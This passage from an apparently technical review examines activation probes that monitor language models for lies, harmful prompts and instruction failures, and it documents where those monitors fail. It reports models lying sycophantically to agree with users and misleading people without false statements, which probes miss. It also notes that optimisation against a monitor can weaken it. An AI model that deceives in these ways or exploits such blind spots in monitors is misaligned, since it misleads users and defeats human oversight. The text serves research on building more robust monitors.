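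Suppose also that each activation has only two numbers. The first is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The second is 3 if the statement contains "not" and 0 if it doesn't. The true examples average (1, 0) and the false ones (0, 3), so the difference-of-means method gives θ = (−1, 3). The midpoint of the two averages scores 4, and the probe classifies any statement that scores higher as false.

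| Statement | Correct label | Activation | Score | Probe's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (1, 0) | −1 | true |
| Rome is not in Italy | false | (0, 3) | 9 | false |
| Rome is not in Spain | true | (1, 3) | 8 | false |
| Rome is in Spain | false | (0, 0) | 0 | true |

The probe has an AUROC of 1 on held-out statements like those in the first two rows and 0 on statements like those in the last two. The activations contain a perfect signal for truth, but the word "not" changes them more, so the probe gives "not" more weight.

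More examples of the first two kinds would not help. If the engineer adds equal numbers of the other two kinds, the second number averages 1.5 for both true and false statements, θ becomes (−1, 0), and the probe gets everything right.

### Truth probes and negation

Researchers have debated this problem most thoroughly in work on truth probes. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained small neural networks to classify statements as true or false from a language model's activations. Their dataset had 6,084 statements on six topics, including animals, cities and inventions, and they tested each probe on a topic left out of its training data. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), the activations came from two models with about 7 billion parameters each.

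Testing on a new topic shows that a probe hasn't just memorised facts about animals, but the sentences in all six topics had similar forms. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the probes on a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model and tested them on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half the negated statements were true. The table shows the range of accuracy across three layers.

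| Training data | Facts | Negated facts | Companies | Negated companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other topics, with hardly any negations | 81–83% | 37–41% | 72–77% | 43–56% |
| All topics, plus negated statements from the other test topic | – | 53–60% | – | 57–63% |

An accuracy of 37% is too far below chance to be the result of random guesses. A probe would score this low if it mostly detected whether the things named in a sentence belong together, since "earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together with or without "doesn't". In the second row, the training data included the original version of every test statement, and the probes still did only a little better than chance.

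Marks and Tegmark accepted the criticism. In a passage quoted by Bajwa and Poesio, they write that such probes may be detecting "other features that correlate with truth on their training data". They then looked for activations that affected the model's output when changed. In those activations they found linear truth directions that worked across topics and sentence structures, though they tested only simple factual statements.

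In 2024, Bürger and colleagues proposed an explanation for the trouble with negation. They suggested that a model represents truth along two directions. A general direction, t_G, points the same way for all statements, while a polarity direction, t_P, reverses when the statement is negated. The part of an activation that depends on truth is then roughly

τ t_G + τ p t_P

where τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. A difference-of-means probe trained only on ordinary statements finds the direction t_G + t_P. On negated statements, the gap between its average scores for true and false statements is proportional to

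(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

The probe still works if the general direction is longer than the polarity direction, t_P, but it gets negated statements backwards if t_P is longer. Training on equal numbers of ordinary and negated statements cancels t_P, just as balanced examples cancelled the effect of "not" above.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that whether the general truth direction or the polarity direction is stronger depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. Between layers 4 and 10, however, its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, a failure that testing only on statements like the training ones would not have revealed. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 38%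 of the variation related to truth and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about a third. In the middle layers, the general direction became the stronger one, and the probe began to work on negated statements too.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute probe failures more to the models than to the probes. They trained probes on ordinary statements about six topics and counted a topic as a pass if the AUROC on negated statements was above 0.5, so even 0.51 would have passed. The probes passed on none of the six topics with Llama-2-7B, on four with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, and on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. But for Llama-3.1-8B they used activations from layer 12 or 13, where the two directions are about equally strong. Some of the failures they attribute to weaker models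 may therefore come from the choice of layer.

On a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, the probes had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58 for statements about animals, compared with 1.0 on the trained model. This showed that the probes hadn't created the truth signal themselves.

### How far does a truth probe reach?

Even at a good layer, a probe trained on simple facts may fail when the model has to work something out. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these statements had an AUROC of 0.82 on them, but one trained on a two-city version scored 0.57. The two-city version requires no real counting, because the model can compare two facts directly. Probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. The harder statements were also longer, so length may explain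 some of the loss.

Sometimes probes fail because the signal gets weaker. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements by adding typos, negating them, translating them into French and Spanish, or reordering the words to match Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*. They trained new probes on each altered version, so the probes were tested on the same kind of text they were trained on. On simple statements, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B started with AUROCs of at least 0.96, and the scores fell as the text became less probable under the model.

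The decline also appeared on questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form, so gaps in the model's knowledge don't fully explain it. Asking the model whether a statement was true was even less robust than probing. These results suggest that broader training data can't fix every failure, because some unusual wording leaves less signal for a probe to detect.

Researchers train many truth probes on text that the monitored model did not write, which could be a problem if the model represents its own statements differently. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro write true and false claims about definitions, facts, logic and fiction, and added examples of ethical and unethical behaviour from an existing dataset. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations for these texts. The probes transferred well between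 the five kinds of text and to most of the earlier tests in which the model wrote its own lies.

The probes failed on two other kinds of lie, with AUROCs of about 0.55. In one, Llama gave up its original answer to a science or mathematics question to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, a prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counted as the lie because it went against what the user expected. That label is debatable, but the sycophancy result is harder to dismiss. The probes failed both on the sycophantic answers, which Llama had written itself, and on the statements in the dishonesty test, which came from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset, so the kind of lie seems to have mattered more than who wrote the text.

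Other evidence suggests that how much it matters who writes the training text, and how, depends on the behaviour. Kirch and colleagues studied training data that the monitored model had not written. According to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026), they found that how the data was generated mattered most for behaviours defined by the intent of a response rather than its surface form.

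Ying and colleagues could predict almost exactly how well a probe trained on one kind of lie would work on another. They compared its weights, w_A, with those of a probe trained on the new kind, w_B:

similarity = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √[(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)]

Σ is the covariance matrix of the new data. This measure explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle between the two directions. The result is less surprising because the measure equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the new data. If one probe ranks the new examples almost perfectly and the other gives nearly the same ranking, the other must do well too. To use this measure, engineers would already need labelled examples of the new kind of lie, so they can't use it to predict a failure that nobody has thought of.

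Truth probes also have a limit that more training data can't remove. A model can mislead someone without saying anything false, and then even a perfect truth probe would find no false statement to flag. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) tested three open models and found that some of them could reliably mislead in this way.

### Harmful requests and their harmless lookalikes

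Probes for malicious prompts have failed even more badly. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on activations from seven models in the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Each classifier was trained on one set of harmless prompts and one set of malicious ones, using the last layer's activations at the last token of each prompt. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same two sets.

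On new sets of malicious prompts, accuracy ranged from 0% to 43%. One probe on Llama-3.1-70B classified 99.4% of familiar prompts correctly, but detected only 0.5% of the malicious prompts in the HarmBench set and 0.4% of those in the AdvBench set. It classified 94.6% of the prompts in a new harmless set correctly, because it labelled almost every prompt harmless.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the probes had learned the style of each dataset. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually scored above 95% accuracy on the same familiar data. To test this further, they had GPT-4o replace the dangerous parts of malicious prompts with harmless ones and keep the rest of each sentence, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then had GPT-4o reword the harmless versions. The table shows accuracy for probes trained on AdvBench and a set of ordinary instructions.

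| Model | Familiar prompts | Harmless content, original phrasing | Harmless content, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The correct label in the last two columns is "harmless", so the probes raised false alarms on about three quarters of the bread-type prompts. Rewording the prompts without changing their meaning removed most of these false alarms. The probes also reacted to individual words, raising false alarms on 40% to 80% of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process".

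Probes on earlier layers did no better on new data, and a nonlinear probe also raised many false alarms on the harmless versions. Yet when asked directly whether prompts were malicious, three of the models were right at least 96.5% of the time on both the harmless and malicious sets. The probes had therefore learned to use something other than harmfulness, even though the models could recognise it.

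The experiment shows how badly a probe can fail when its training data are narrow, but the problem is probably less severe for a carefully built monitor. Each probe was trained on only two datasets, so it could have used any consistent difference between them as a shortcut. The accuracy figures also depend on a fixed threshold, and a probe with the wrong threshold can still rank prompts usefully, as the lie detectors described earlier did.

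Performance drops less when researchers train probes on many datasets and test them on one left out of training. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) cites a study by Fomin that found AUROC was 0.08 to 0.16 lower on left-out datasets than on familiar ones. That drop is still large enough to matter for a monitor that can tolerate few false alarms.

### When the model changes

A company may update a model many times after building a probe for it. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B and applied them unchanged to updated versions. The probes detected harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, and personal information, and distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them.

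Some of the updates quantized the model, storing its numbers with less precision to save memory. Others fine-tuned it with low-rank adapters, which are small trainable matrices. Duan tested 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer, update and random training sample.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | Share losing at least 0.05 | Share ending below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, three types | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1–3% | 0% |
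| Fine-tuning with adapters | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| The same, with adapters merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| Fine-tuning a quantized model | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

Fine-tuning is meant to change the model, and even a small adapter can shift the activations enough to make a fixed probe's predictions wrong. Quantization is designed to preserve the model's behaviour, and the activations apparently stay similar too.

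The type of probe mattered almost as much as the type of update. Across updates, 57% of the probes for personal information lost at least 0.05, compared with 8% of the probes that distinguish unsafe requests from safe lookalikes. The personal-information probes were weaker to begin with, and some of the fine-tuning had specifically taught the models to remove such information. However, fine-tuning on safety left the probes for unsafe requests fairly stable, so retraining a behaviour doesn't always ruin the probe for it.

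Probes can miss substantially more cases even when their AUROC falls only slightly. The median AUROC of the high-stakes probes fell by 0.014, but the share of high-stakes cases they caught at a 1% false positive rate fell by about 12 percentage points. In a smaller comparison, AUROC fell by 0.08 for probes applied to the model's responses and by 0.03 for those applied only to the prompt, so probes that monitor what the model writes may be especially vulnerable.

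The new model's activations usually still contained the signal. In 42 of the combinations, Duan retrained the probes on these activations and recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Retraining is fairly easy if the old labels still apply, because the engineer only has to run the labelled prompts through the new model and fit the probe again. It takes more work if the labels describe the model's own behaviour, such as whether it answers a question correctly, because the new version may behave differently and someone has to collect new labels.

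Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. It takes three steps:

1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and record both sets of activations.
2. Find a matrix A that turns the new activations into the old ones as closely as possible, so that A × a(new) ≈ a(old).
3. Apply A to each new activation before giving it to the old probe.

In a test of 216 combinations, 111 had lost enough AUROC to need repair. This method repaired all of them by a lenient standard, which required recovering only half of the loss. On average, the probes recovered much more than that. The repaired probes for personal information scored between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 on the original model. When Duan deliberately mismatched the pairs of activations, the method made the probes worse, so its success depended on the matched prompts.

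An engineer with many probes can also choose which to check first. Duan trained a model to predict how much an update would damage a probe, using facts available before the update's effect is known, such as the probe's original accuracy and how far apart the two groups' activations were. When checks were limited to 30% of the combinations, the model's predictions identified up to 38 percentage points more of the serious losses than the best simple rule.

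These results come from two fairly small models, and every update kept the original architecture. If a company replaces a model with one whose activations have a different length, the old probe can't run on it, so the engineer has to train a new probe.

Retraining on the old examples may not be enough after a larger change. Ying and colleagues trained separate probes on the original Llama models and on the chat versions made from them. Probes trained on other kinds of falsehood detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the original 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.62 in the chat version. The further training made sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods inside the model. A retrained probe could therefore do as well as before on its own test data but miss lies that the old probe would have caught.

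Optimisation against a monitor can also weaken it, as *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) confirms.

### Covering more situations

The most direct remedy for unfamiliar inputs is to include them in the probe's training data. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their kinds of truth and lying together, it did about as well on each kind as a probe trained specifically for it, including on the two kinds of lie that the other probes had missed. A single direction therefore worked for every kind, but finding it required training on more than one kind of example.

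Checkervarty measured how much data this takes. Four language models wrote training conversations for three probes on Gemma-3-27B. One probe detected high-stakes situations, another detected replies that could harm a person, and the third checked whether a reply followed the user's instructions. The conversations were of several kinds, which for the third probe included replies that refused a harmless request, contradicted a document the user had supplied, or repeated an old answer after the user had provided a new document.

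The high-stakes probes stopped improving much after 110 to 170 examples, and the harm probes after 110 to 350. The instruction probes needed at least 350, and two of the four were still improving at 590. The table shows the number of examples at which a probe had made half its total improvement, and the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind of conversation and tested on the others.

| | High-stakes | Harmful replies | Following instructions |
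|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of conversation | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Examples for half the improvement, one kind only | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Examples for half the improvement, median of all experiments | 22 | 22 | 164 |
| AUROC on other kinds, generated text | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| AUROC on other kinds, real text | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

The probe learned each kind of instruction failure almost as easily as a kind of high-stakes conversation. But examples of one kind of instruction failure did little to help it detect another, so it needed enough examples of each. Checkervarty estimates that this lack of transfer accounts for 79% of the gap between how much data the probe needed for instructions and for the other two behaviours on generated text, and 66% on real text.

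The same idea may help explain why, as described earlier, a few examples were enough for a spam probe while a probe for cyber misuse was still improving at a million labelled chunks. Spam messages may have much in common with one another.

An engineer can estimate the need before seeing any real traffic. The procedure is to list the K kinds of conversation the monitor should cover, generate examples of each, train a probe on one kind at a time, and measure its average AUROC, T, on the others. The number of mixed examples needed is then roughly the number needed for one kind multiplied by

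R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

For high-stakes situations, K is 4 and T is 0.98, so R is about 1.1, and examples of one kind can nearly replace examples of another. For instructions, K is 6 and T is 0.80, so R is 3, but the measured value was about 5. The formula is therefore only a rough guide. On real text, its estimate was within a factor of two of the measured value for 12 of the 14 test sets. It can't account for a kind of conversation that the engineer forgot to list.

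Telling the generating model which kinds of conversation to write helped most where the kinds had least in common. It raised the AUROC for instructions by 0.14 to 0.18 with three of the four generating models, but by at most 0.03 for harmful replies. Using other models to find conversations that the probe misclassified, and adding these to the training data, raised the AUROC by 0.12 for instructions, 0.05 for high-stakes situations and less than 0.01 for harmful replies. The resulting probes were no better than those trained on the best training sets written from a prompt.

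More generated text can't fully replace real examples. Probes trained on real conversations of the right kind reached AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00, while those trained on generated versions levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96 as more were added. Checkervarty studied only three behaviours, so the exact numbers may not apply to others.

### Asking the model to classify the input

Models can often recognise harm when asked, so another remedy is to ask the model about the input before reading its activations, as Tillman and Mossing did. David and Fomin added an instruction after the user's message telling the model to begin its response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe read the activation at the end of the instruction, and the software then removed the instruction so that it didn't affect the reply. This required processing only 29 extra tokens.

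They trained the probes on 12 of 13 datasets and tested them on the one left out. The instruction raised the average AUROC by 0.038 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.032 on Gemma-4-12B, but by only 0.006 on Qwen3.5-9B, where the probe already did well. The gains were largest on difficult datasets. On HarmBench, for example, the AUROC for Llama rose from 0.81 to 0.91.

Asking the model to sort inputs into classes called "A" and "B", without explaining what they meant, worked almost as well. On Llama, adding an irrelevant fact about the ocean or telling the model to read the message carefully didn't help. The request to classify seems to matter more than the class names, although naming the real classes helped at very low false positive rates.

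Instructions also changed how well truth probes transferred in Poulis and colleagues' experiments. A probe trained on sums with two operations worked poorly on simple facts when the model only read the statements. When the prompts asked the model to judge whether each statement was correct, the probe's average AUROC on those facts was 0.96. But a probe trained without such a question could do much worse when the prompt included one, so the engineer has to use the same instruction in training and use.

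The improvement is useful given how little computation it takes, but an average gain of up to 0.04 is only a quarter to a half of the gap Fomin found between familiar and left-out datasets.
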